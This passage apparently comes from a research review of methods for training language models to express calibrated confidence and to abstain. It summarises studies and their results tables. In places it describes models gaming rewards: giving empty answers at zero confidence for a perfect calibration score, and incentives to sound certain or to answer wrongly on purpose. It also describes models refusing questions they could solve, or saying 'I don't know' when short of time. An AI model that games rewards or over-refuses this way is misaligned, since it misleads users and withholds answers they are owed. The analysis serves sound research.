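| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 42.5 → 34.9 | 46.5% → 44.6% | 54.4% → 48.6% |
| Object counting | 50.8 → 44.1 | 49.1% → 50.9% | 49.9% → 53.1% |
| Professional knowledge | 40.8 → 33.2 | 50.5% → 48.0% | 49.4% → 52.6% |
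| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 → 80.3 | 11.0% → 10.5% | 50.2% → 53.4% |

Calibration error fell on every test, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. PPO-M also reduced calibration error on all six and changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. But the last column fell slightly on average, because sharp falls on two tests outweighed small gains on the other four. The model mostly became less confident in general, without getting better overall at telling which of its answers were right. Many users would still find its confidence scores nearly useless. On GSM8K, it got about one answer in ten right, but its average stated confidence was still around 90 per cent.

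The PPO-C formula may explain some of this, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjustment changes linearly with stated confidence, so a model does best by claiming full certainty when its expected score is above average and no confidence when it is below. An honest "60 per cent" never earns more than both extremes. The formula also uses the reward model's score in place of correctness, so a well-written wrong answer can still earn more by sounding certain. However, using this score means the method needs no answer key, so it suits open-ended requests.

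A control experiment gives good evidence that the bias in reward models causes some of the overconfidence. The researchers added requests for a confidence score to the training prompts but did not correct the reward. Llama3-8B was then worse calibrated than after standard PPO on five of the six tests.

The corrections had little effect on general helpfulness as judged by AI. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 out of 10 after standard PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. The other model in the study, Mistral-7B, improved in three of the four corresponding comparisons. The models weren't asked for confidence scores in these tests, so the results mainly show that the training did no general damage and leave open whether people find an answer more or less helpful when it expresses doubt.

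### Training for what a listener will believe

Another approach bases the reward on how a reply affects a reader. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models with a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. This method captures signs of confidence that a score from 0 to 10 would miss, such as an authoritative tone or an invented memory of seeing a film in the cinema.

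The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had Mistral-7B write ten replies to each. They removed the answer itself from the reply, so that the listener had to judge by the rest of the wording. The listener, also Mistral-7B, gave a probability of accepting the reply. The researchers counted probabilities above 66 per cent, the median, as acceptance, and then compared replies to the same question using this order:

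- Best: a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects.
- Next: a right answer that the listener rejects.
- Worst: a wrong answer that the listener accepts.

This produced about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies, which they used for direct preference optimisation.

In a trial with five crowdworkers, the trained model's wording helped people judge its answers. The researchers excluded questions whose answers a crowdworker already knew.

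| Replies from Mistral-7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

With humility training, people accepted 15 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer. If a person gains a point for accepting a right answer and loses one for accepting a wrong one, the total rises from −1 to 13. If they lose three points for accepting a wrong answer, it rises from −65 to −21, which is still worse than the zero they would get by rejecting everything. The trial was small, but it is one of the few direct tests of whether humility training improves what people do with an answer.

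Automatic tests suggest a larger loss of helpfulness. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the share of replies with no answer rose from 0.8 to 25.3 per cent, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. The share of right answers that the simulated listener accepted fell from 76 to 55 per cent, partly because the model abstained more. The original model was much less accurate on the questions that the trained model skipped, so many of the abstentions were warranted, but not all. For example, when asked which number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

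Training for correct answers alone, without the listener, similarly lowered the share of right answers accepted, to 52 per cent, but it helped the listener tell right answers from wrong ones much less than LACIE did. Considering the listener therefore had a benefit beyond the caution that both kinds of training produced.

The effect on abstention also depended on the starting model. The chat version of Llama3-70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, abstained on 2.3 per cent of questions before LACIE and 4.6 per cent after. The listener accepted 87 per cent of the model's right answers, down from 98 per cent, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 76 to 79 per cent. A well-trained assistant may therefore gain less than the result for the base version of Mistral suggests.

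LACIE training raised Mistral-7B's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 0.27 to 0.55 but lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90. TruthfulQA was not part of the training, and an automatic judge gave both scores. Much of the fall in informativeness probably comes from abstentions, since "I don't know" generally scores zero. Training for correct answers alone had smaller effects, raising truthfulness to 0.39 and lowering informativeness to 0.97.

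Because the preference order treats a wrong answer that sounds doubtful as no worse than a right answer that sounds confident, a model would lose nothing by deliberately giving wrong answers in a doubtful tone. There was no sign of this in the human trial, where the model gave 37 right answers both before and after training. But training also changed the model's tone in an unwelcome way. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model gave the right answer with "Confidence: 100%" and "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such replies annoying, but they did not measure how much people liked them.

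### Rewarding the reader's forecast

LACIE's listener either accepts or rejects an answer, which suits short replies to trivia questions. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extend the idea to whole paragraphs, with a reader who assigns a probability to each possible answer. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

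The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B to state its confidence. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model combine them into one summary. If 90 per cent of the samples credited a song to one band and 5 per cent to another, the summary would give those levels of confidence. Fine-tuning on the summaries taught Llama to write such statements in a single attempt.

The second stage used reinforcement learning:

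1. Take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a broader request, such as a paragraph on the subject.
2. Have the model write the paragraph without seeing the question.
3. Give the paragraph and the question to a simulated reader, which lists possible answers and gives each one a probability.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

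This logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's evidence gives one diagnosis a 60 per cent chance of being right and another 40 per cent. If the paragraph leads the reader to those probabilities, the average reward is −0.67. If it leads the reader to 99 and 1 per cent, the average reward falls to −1.85, because the reader is almost certain of the wrong diagnosis 40 per cent of the time. Unlike PPO-C, this method rewards an intermediate probability when it matches the evidence. It also favours naming the second diagnosis over abstaining, since the reader may need it.

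The simulated reader judged each possible answer separately, so its probabilities could add up to more than 100 per cent. Without a correction, a paragraph might have earned a high reward by leading the reader to rate several answers as nearly certain. Band and colleagues prevented this by penalising totals that differed from 100 per cent.

The comparison model was trained by reinforcement learning only to give correct answers. Readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated after reading the linguistically calibrated model's paragraphs than after reading the comparison model's, and at least as accurate. This was true for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The linguistically calibrated model also used a wide range of confidence levels instead of stating its average accuracy every time.

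The improvement carried over to biographies, a task absent from the training. But Band and colleagues attribute part of the rise in accuracy there to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Such claims can also make a biography less useful. The model's biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, for example, expressed uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so the two options were misleading even though the biography acknowledged doubt.

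These results are among the strongest evidence that training for calibration need not reduce the number of correct answers. They are weaker evidence on whether people would want to use the model. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew and asked them to make forecasts, so the readers had good reason to pay attention to the percentages. Nearly every sentence in the biography of Byrne includes a statement of confidence. Someone who wanted a quick introduction might find this tiring, but the study did not measure that.

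### Rewarding a model's judgement of itself

All these methods base the reward on correct answers or on a reward model's score. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, add a reward for expressing uncertainty that matches the model's internal confidence, the goal that Yona and colleagues proposed. They estimate internal confidence by asking the model the same question several times and checking how much its answers agree. In the birthday example, three different dates from three attempts would mean low confidence in each.

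The researchers, from Yale and Google, first fine-tuned each model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. The training then had these steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Reward each reply mainly for confidence scores that match the model's internal confidence. Give further rewards for correct answers, for confidence that matches accuracy, and for the right format.
3. Ask the model what share of its confidence scores it thinks are faithful, and compare this prediction with the measured share.
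4. Calculate Z as 1 minus the squared difference between the two shares.
5. If a reply is more faithful than the group average, multiply its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z. Leave the others unchanged.

Suppose a reply's faithfulness reward is 0.2 above average, and 80 per cent of its scores are faithful. If the model predicted 90 per cent, Z is 0.99 and the advantage becomes 0.398, but if it predicted 20 per cent, Z is 0.64 and the advantage is 0.328. The model therefore learns most from faithful replies that it also judges correctly.

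Finally, a separate language model turns the scores into ordinary hedges suited to the reader. Because this happens after training, a developer can change the style of the hedges without retraining the model.

The table gives averages over ten tests. The researchers trained the models on only 2,000 questions, all from one of those tests. A faithfulness score of 100 would mean that stated and internal confidence always match. The Brier score compares internal confidence with correctness, and lower is better.

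| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Without the self-judgement step | 77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | Full method | 84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Without the self-judgement step | 51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | Full method | 83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The full method made both models much more faithful without reducing their original accuracy. Qwen needed the self-judgement step, without which it became slightly less faithful. For Llama, the step raised faithfulness but worsened the Brier score, so the model's internal confidence predicted less accurately whether it was right. Turning the scores into words reduced Llama's faithfulness by only two points and left Qwen's unchanged.

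Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training questions. The successful version used the questions on which the model rated its own hedging highest and lowest. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen's faithfulness still rose to 76, but its accuracy fell from 55 to 23 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.18, the best of any version, because a model that is usually wrong can score well by assigning low confidence to its answers. A developer who looked only at faithfulness and the Brier score would have missed the drop in accuracy.

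Faithfulness is also a poor measure of how useful a model is. Even with prompts designed to improve their hedging, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70 and GPT-5 scored 61, both below the small trained models. But they answered 78 and 69 per cent of the questions correctly, so a user would usually learn more from them. A model can also express high confidence in a wrong answer and still be faithful, if it gives that answer every time.

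Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the final replies with those of an earlier fine-tuning method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. People judged the new method's hedges more helpful 95 per cent of the time, and the older method's were often repetitive. The wording of a hedge can therefore make a large difference to how helpful people find it. The comparison doesn't show whether people prefer the hedged replies to the original model's, which we would need to know to measure how much helpfulness is lost by training for humility.

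### What the written principles ask for

Developers' current principles cover uncertainty much more directly than the 16 principles of 2022 did. OpenAI's Model Spec roughly ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking avoids the weakness in LACIE's preference order because it places a hedged wrong answer below every right one.

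But a ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge. The table gives two sets of scores that both fit OpenAI's order, and the behaviour that scores highest under each.

| Scores, from best outcome to worst | Abstain if the chance of being right is | Hedge | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −2 | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1, −2 | Below 10% | 10% to 95% | Above 95% |

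A model trained on the second set would hedge most of its answers, far more than one trained on the first. Two developers could therefore follow the same principle and build assistants that differ greatly in how cautious they seem. Whoever turns the principle into a reward, or the model that applies it, has to judge how much helpfulness to give up for humility.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence and warns against deliberately vague answers. It also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant and treats unhelpfulness as a real drawback. Together, these principles describe epistemic humility fairly well.

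Both companies' documents also limit deference to users' opinions while calling for deference to their decisions. They tell models not to flatter users and to respect people's right to make their own choices. But stating a principle doesn't ensure that training achieves it. The Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on written principles for hedging or deference and compared its helpfulness before and after. This is a serious gap, because written principles are the most direct way for a developer to ask for humility without needless caveats. Constitutional AI shows that principles can reduce evasive refusals, but it tested them on harmful requests. The methods that improved calibration instead based their rewards on correct answers, reward model scores or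 repeated sampling. Results from released models can't fill the gap, because developers change many other things between versions.

A suitable experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with the principles on uncertainty and one without. It would count how many correct answers are lost because the model abstains, and it would have people both rate the replies and act on them. It should also compare a judge that is given only the text with one that is also given an estimate of the answering model's reliability, such as how often its repeated answers agree.

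## Experiments with reinforcement learning on questions that can be checked

When training questions have known answers, a developer can grade a model with an answer key instead of a reward model, which can score a wrong answer highly because it sounds confident. The developer can also directly set the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, as the threshold formula requires. The experiments below cover abstention and stated confidence, but not deference to users' opinions or decisions. They measure helpfulness by the number of correct answers a model gives.

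Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

### What training for accuracy alone does to doubt

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent. But when asked for its confidence, the trained model nearly always gave a figure of 90 to 100 per cent, and these figures separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The original model was already very overconfident, and on six tests unlike the training questions, training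 raised calibration error from 40 to 46 percentage points while hardly changing accuracy.

Training for reasoning also often makes models worse at abstaining, according to Damani and colleagues, who cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues. Song, Shi and Zhao reported a related problem in 2025, which Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list as "refusal erosion" in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. This happens because abstaining earns the same reward as guessing wrongly. If one of eight attempts at a question is a lucky guess, an "I don't know" among the others earns less than the average and becomes less probable. If all eight attempts fail, they all earn the same, so the reward doesn't make abstaining more probable in that case either.

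### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward for "I don't know". The table gives the results on questions from medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers and "I don't know" as a fifth option. The second column is calculated from the threshold formula and is not in the paper.

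| Reward for "I don't know" | Predicted threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no option to abstain | – | 46.8 / 53.2 / – | 67.5 / 32.5 / – |
| No training, option to abstain | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
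| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first trained row fits the theory well. A random choice among four answers is right 25 per cent of the time, so at a threshold of 25 per cent abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. Qwen abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At the highest reward, it gave 19.5 fewer right answers and 22.2 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the original model did when it had to answer. This is barely worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but clearly worthwhile if it does three times as much harm.

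Granite's behaviour is harder to explain. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, it answered 21 per cent of the questions and got about 71 per cent of those right. That is above the 65 per cent threshold for a reward of 0.3, so it should have kept answering them when the reward rose, but it stopped answering altogether. Under the new reward, its earlier behaviour would have earned an average of about 0.32 points per question, only slightly more than the 0.30 it earns by always abstaining. Users, however, would lose the few fairly reliable answers it used to give.

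The test had about 100 questions, so a figure near 50 per cent could be off by about 10 points. Granite's jump from 7 to 78 per cent abstention is far too large to be chance, but most of the smaller differences could be. There is also no sign that training improved Qwen's trade-off between how many questions it answered and how accurate it was. With a reward of −0.25, the trained model answered about as many questions as the untrained model did when given the option to abstain, but got 64 per cent of them right, compared with 71 per cent for the untrained model.

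On open-ended mathematics, Granite never abstained after training with the reward, although its accuracy rose from about 50 to 66 per cent. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03 per cent of attempts. With eight attempts per question, only about one question in 400 would have produced an "I don't know" for the training to reward.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30 per cent of questions. After reinforcement learning, the model got 35 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong and abstained on 39 per cent. The researchers present this as a success because wrong answers fell by half from the original level. But the model trained without this step got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong, which is better unless an error does nearly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Choosing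 the "I don't know" examples by the model's own mistakes, as in R-Tuning, worked even worse. That model became more cautious, but only 39 per cent of the answers it did give were right, less than before training.

### Why training can end in constant abstention

Che and colleagues explain how a sensible reward can produce a model that never answers. They start from a model that answers a question with probability p. If answering gains m points on average compared with abstaining, training changes the model's tendency to answer by an amount proportional to:

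p × (1 − p) × m

When p is 50 per cent, the first two terms multiply to 0.25. When p is 0.1 per cent, they multiply to about 0.001, so the push toward answering is 250 times weaker, even if answering would gain a lot of reward. The model almost never tries to answer, so it almost never receives the reward that would reinforce answering.

This does harm because a model uses the same parameters for every question. If it learned a separate tendency for each question, p would fall only where answering loses points. In the earlier example of 100 questions, answering all of them with a penalty of 3 scores −52, so training pushes the model towards abstaining on average. This also lowers p on the 50 easy questions, where answering gains an average of 0.6 points per question.

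Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a KL penalty. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back towards the original model contains the same factor, p × (1 − p), so it weakens along with the reward's push. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement while the model stopped answering.

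The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, in three runs. The model's first word determined whether it answered or refused. On 500 questions that it usually got right, the typical probability of answering fell from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into refusing, but it resumed most of its answers after more than 6,000 steps.

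Collapse can happen only if answering every question would score worse than abstaining, which means that the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. The medical results fit this. Granite, whose original accuracy was 46.8 per cent, kept answering at thresholds of 25 and 37.5 per cent but mostly stopped at 50 and 65 per cent. Qwen's original accuracy of 67.5 per cent was above all four thresholds, though only just above the last. But low accuracy doesn't make collapse inevitable. Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, with its wrong answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining, this version abstained on only 7 per cent of questions.

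TruthRL uses the same rewards that led Granite to abstain on 78 per cent of questions, yet its developers reported fewer hallucinations without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were probably easy enough, or came with enough search results, for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. A developer can check this before training by comparing the model's accuracy with the threshold. The live experiments used questions chosen to cause collapse and forced the model to choose at its first word whether to answer, so they don't show how often collapse happens when a model can refuse in its own words.

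### An objective that keeps the model trying

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same collapse outside question answering. They trained a small neural network to cross a maze or retreat to a safe square that was much easier to reach. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating earned a fixed reward c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. With one standard algorithm, the network always retreated when c was 0.3 or above and almost never retreated when c was 0.1. Only a narrow range between these values gave useful behaviour, so the developer would have to search for the right c on every new task.

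Their solution is to maximise a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent adds as much as raising it from 40 to 80 per cent. Training therefore still gives a model that has almost stopped attempting questions a strong incentive to attempt them.

Suppose a model has a fixed chance q of being right whenever it answers. If q is at least c, the formula gives its highest value when the model always answers. If q is lower, the value is highest when the model answers a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the model should therefore answer 40 per cent of the time, although under the ordinary reward it should always abstain. The method allows some unwise attempts so that the model can keep learning.

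On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. If the comparison model never abstained, it got about 21 per cent of the problems right, so the cautious model got about 18 per cent right and answered only 27 per cent. About two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were right, compared with one in five of the comparison model's. The loss is about 15 per cent of the problems the comparison model solved, but few users would object, since with that model they would have to find the right answers among four times as many wrong ones.

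### Separate models for different penalties

Stating the penalties had only a weak effect, so Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns minus the penalty. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 difficult competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

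| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The first unit of penalty produced most of the benefit. It removed about five wrong answers per 100 problems while losing less than one right answer. Abstaining at random on 6 per cent of the problems would have lost more than five right answers and avoided less than one wrong one, so the model clearly had some ability to recognise its errors. A little over a quarter of the fall in wrong answers came from better formatting, because the researchers counted malformed answers as wrong and the penalty made these rarer.

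Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 avoided 2.5 wrong answers per 100 but lost 19 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 gained almost nothing. The researchers selected each model using the same problems on which they reported its results, so all of these figures are probably slightly too good.

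Similar experiments with Qwen3-1.7B used logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 per cent of the easy puzzles early in training, and stopping the run then would have produced a nearly useless model. Later in training, it abstained on about 10 per cent.

The puzzles also show over-abstention directly, because the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on puzzles it could solve. Each time it abstained, the researchers asked it again, up to 64 attempts in total. Right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, while abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent. About four in five of the new answers were therefore right, far above the 50 per cent threshold.

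The models' explanations for abstaining fit this. Of the 44 responses that the researchers read, 59 per cent mentioned effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and 23 per cent said the puzzle was too hard. Training limited the length of responses, so abandoning a long argument could be the best way to avoid a penalty. When a model says "I don't know" because it is short of time, a user who takes this as ignorance will be misled about what the model can do.

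Several models can also be used in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing any question it declines to answer to a less cautious one. On the competition problems, four models used this way got 88.5 per cent right and 6.9 per cent wrong. The model trained without a penalty got the same share right but 11.4 per cent wrong. The lower error rate required training four models and making an average of 1.53 attempts per problem.

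### One model that follows a stated target

Keeping a separate model for each level of risk is inconvenient. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with penalties from 0 to 10 stated in the question, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

He and colleagues trace a similar failure in earlier work to the way GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a model abstains seven times and gives one wrong answer, the wrong answer ends up 2.65 standard deviations below the average whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The division cancels the size of the penalty whenever a group contains only two different rewards, and most groups contain one or two. Che and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion and calculated that once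 a model rarely answers, it learns the 50 per cent threshold that goes with a penalty of 1, whatever penalty the developer chose.

Removing the division preserves the penalty, but questions with high targets can then dominate training because they require far larger penalties than those with low targets. He and colleagues therefore shrink all the rewards for high targets by the same factor, which leaves each threshold unchanged. They begin training without this correction, when the contrast between targets matters most, and introduce it gradually. The division can't explain the weak response that Mohamadi and colleagues saw, because their version of GRPO already left it out, but the dominance of high penalties may have contributed.

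The resulting method, RLEC, worked with models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. When the stated target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the smaller model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its selective accuracy rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Models trained with TruthRL or the earlier method hardly changed. When told to answer everything, the smaller RLEC model got 57.4 per cent right, compared with 58.2 per cent after training for accuracy alone, and the larger one got 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.0. A user who wants a guess therefore loses almost no accuracy. However, the smaller model's selective accuracy was still well short of the 90 per cent target, so the number in the prompt adjusts the model's caution but does not guarantee reliability.

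Arora and colleagues also trained a single model for several levels of caution, using instructions such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". Ordinary users seem more likely to write an instruction like that than to state a confidence target.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer decides afterwards which answers to withhold. Damani and colleagues had already trained models in this way with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

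correctness − (c − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second term is the Brier penalty. At full confidence, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores -1. A wrong answer with no confidence scores 0.

If the model states its true chance q of being right, the average Brier penalty is q(1 − q), so the average reward is q − q(1 − q), which equals q². An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance earns 0.01. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The Brier score alone creates an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, which the correctness term removes.

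The table compares RLCR with training for accuracy alone. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. In the last column, 50 per cent is again no better than chance.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 53 | 54% |
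| | Accuracy alone | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| | Accuracy alone, plus classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 66% |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other tests | No training | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| | Accuracy alone | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| | Accuracy alone, plus classifier | 53.9% | 24 | 58% |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

RLCR greatly improved calibration, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance on 1,000 questions. The last column is more important for users because it shows that the stated confidence became a useful guide to which answers to check. Results were similar for two other models, although Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 36 to 23 points.

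The model trained for accuracy alone already contained some of this information. Damani and colleagues also measured the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, this probability was higher for right answers than for wrong ones 72 per cent of the time, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On that test, RLCR mainly taught the model to express a difference between right and wrong answers that was already present in its probabilities. On the other six tests, the same measure reached only 60 per cent, compared with 68 for RLCR's stated confidence, so the training seems to have made the model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

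Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the discussion of doubt. When the researchers asked the accuracy-only model to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its error rose from 3 to 9 points, and its responses were less than half as long. A developer could therefore keep most of the improvement without making every answer much longer.

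In another comparison, the researchers continued training the accuracy-trained model with the Brier term alone. Its accuracy fell to zero as it gave empty or trivial answers with 0 per cent confidence, which earned a perfect calibration score. They prevented this by letting the calibration reward affect only the discussion and the confidence figure. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0 per cent and calibration error was 8 points. The confidence figures were lower but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since right answers had the higher confidence only 53 per cent of the time.

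When correctness and calibration have equal weight, the reward gives little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. The average reward is q², so raising the chance of success, q, from 0 to 10 per cent adds only 0.01. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight; with a weight of 2, the same improvement adds 0.11. When they trained models with this weight, accuracy and calibration both improved. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have stated it accurately in words.

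### Confidence scores compared with trained abstention

In theory, a calibrated confidence score can do everything trained abstention does, since a developer can withhold answers that score below any chosen threshold. Three of the studies tested this by comparing their own methods with RLCR.

Mohamadi and colleagues found little difference between Reinforced Hesitation and RLCR at low penalties. At a penalty of 10, both methods gave wrong answers to just under 3 per cent of the competition problems, but Reinforced Hesitation got 62.9 per cent right and RLCR only 42.7 per cent. Arora and colleagues also report that their method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR on mathematics. He and colleagues found that, with the larger model, RLEC and RLCR were similarly accurate on the questions they answered when both answered the same share of questions.

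Part of RLCR's disadvantage at high penalties may come from rounding. The RLCR model trained by He and colleagues stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. A penalty of 10 calls for a threshold of 91 per cent, which would discard every answer marked 90 per cent. If Mohamadi and colleagues' model also rounded this way, finer confidence scores might recover many of the lost answers. The researchers also trained their own versions of RLCR, and developers usually put more effort into tuning the method they are proposing. The evidence that trained abstention gives a better curve is therefore suggestive at high penalties and weak elsewhere.

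RLCR improved the curve most clearly on unfamiliar tests, where it made confidence more informative without reducing accuracy. RLEC mostly lets users choose where on the curve a model operates. Changing the reward for "I don't know" in the medical experiment also moved the models along their curves. Fine-tuning Granite to abstain before training it on mathematics left it on a worse curve.

Training a model to abstain can also limit what it learns. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. When later told to answer every question, the model was as accurate as RLCR on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 31 points. It had learned to judge whether its chance of being right was above 50 per cent, but a user needs a more precise estimate to decide whether to check an answer or act on it.

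### From checkable questions to conversation

Even among questions with known answers, training on one kind carries over unevenly to others. He and colleagues used RLEC to train models on mathematics and on HotpotQA, where the relevant text accompanies the question. On school mathematics, the model met every target. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts, the larger model's selective accuracy fell an average of 37 percentage points short of the target. Its score was negative and worse than that of a program that always abstains, though a model trained for accuracy alone scored more than twice as far below zero. The method is therefore least reliable on obscure facts, such as someone's birthday, which are also where a user is least able to notice an error.

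Training on a narrow set of questions can also make a model less accurate on other subjects. Damani and colleagues tried a version of RLCR for mathematics that began with fine-tuning on 500 examples. It was the best calibrated of all the methods, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent after training for accuracy alone. Testing only mathematics would not have revealed this problem. The model often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8 per cent.

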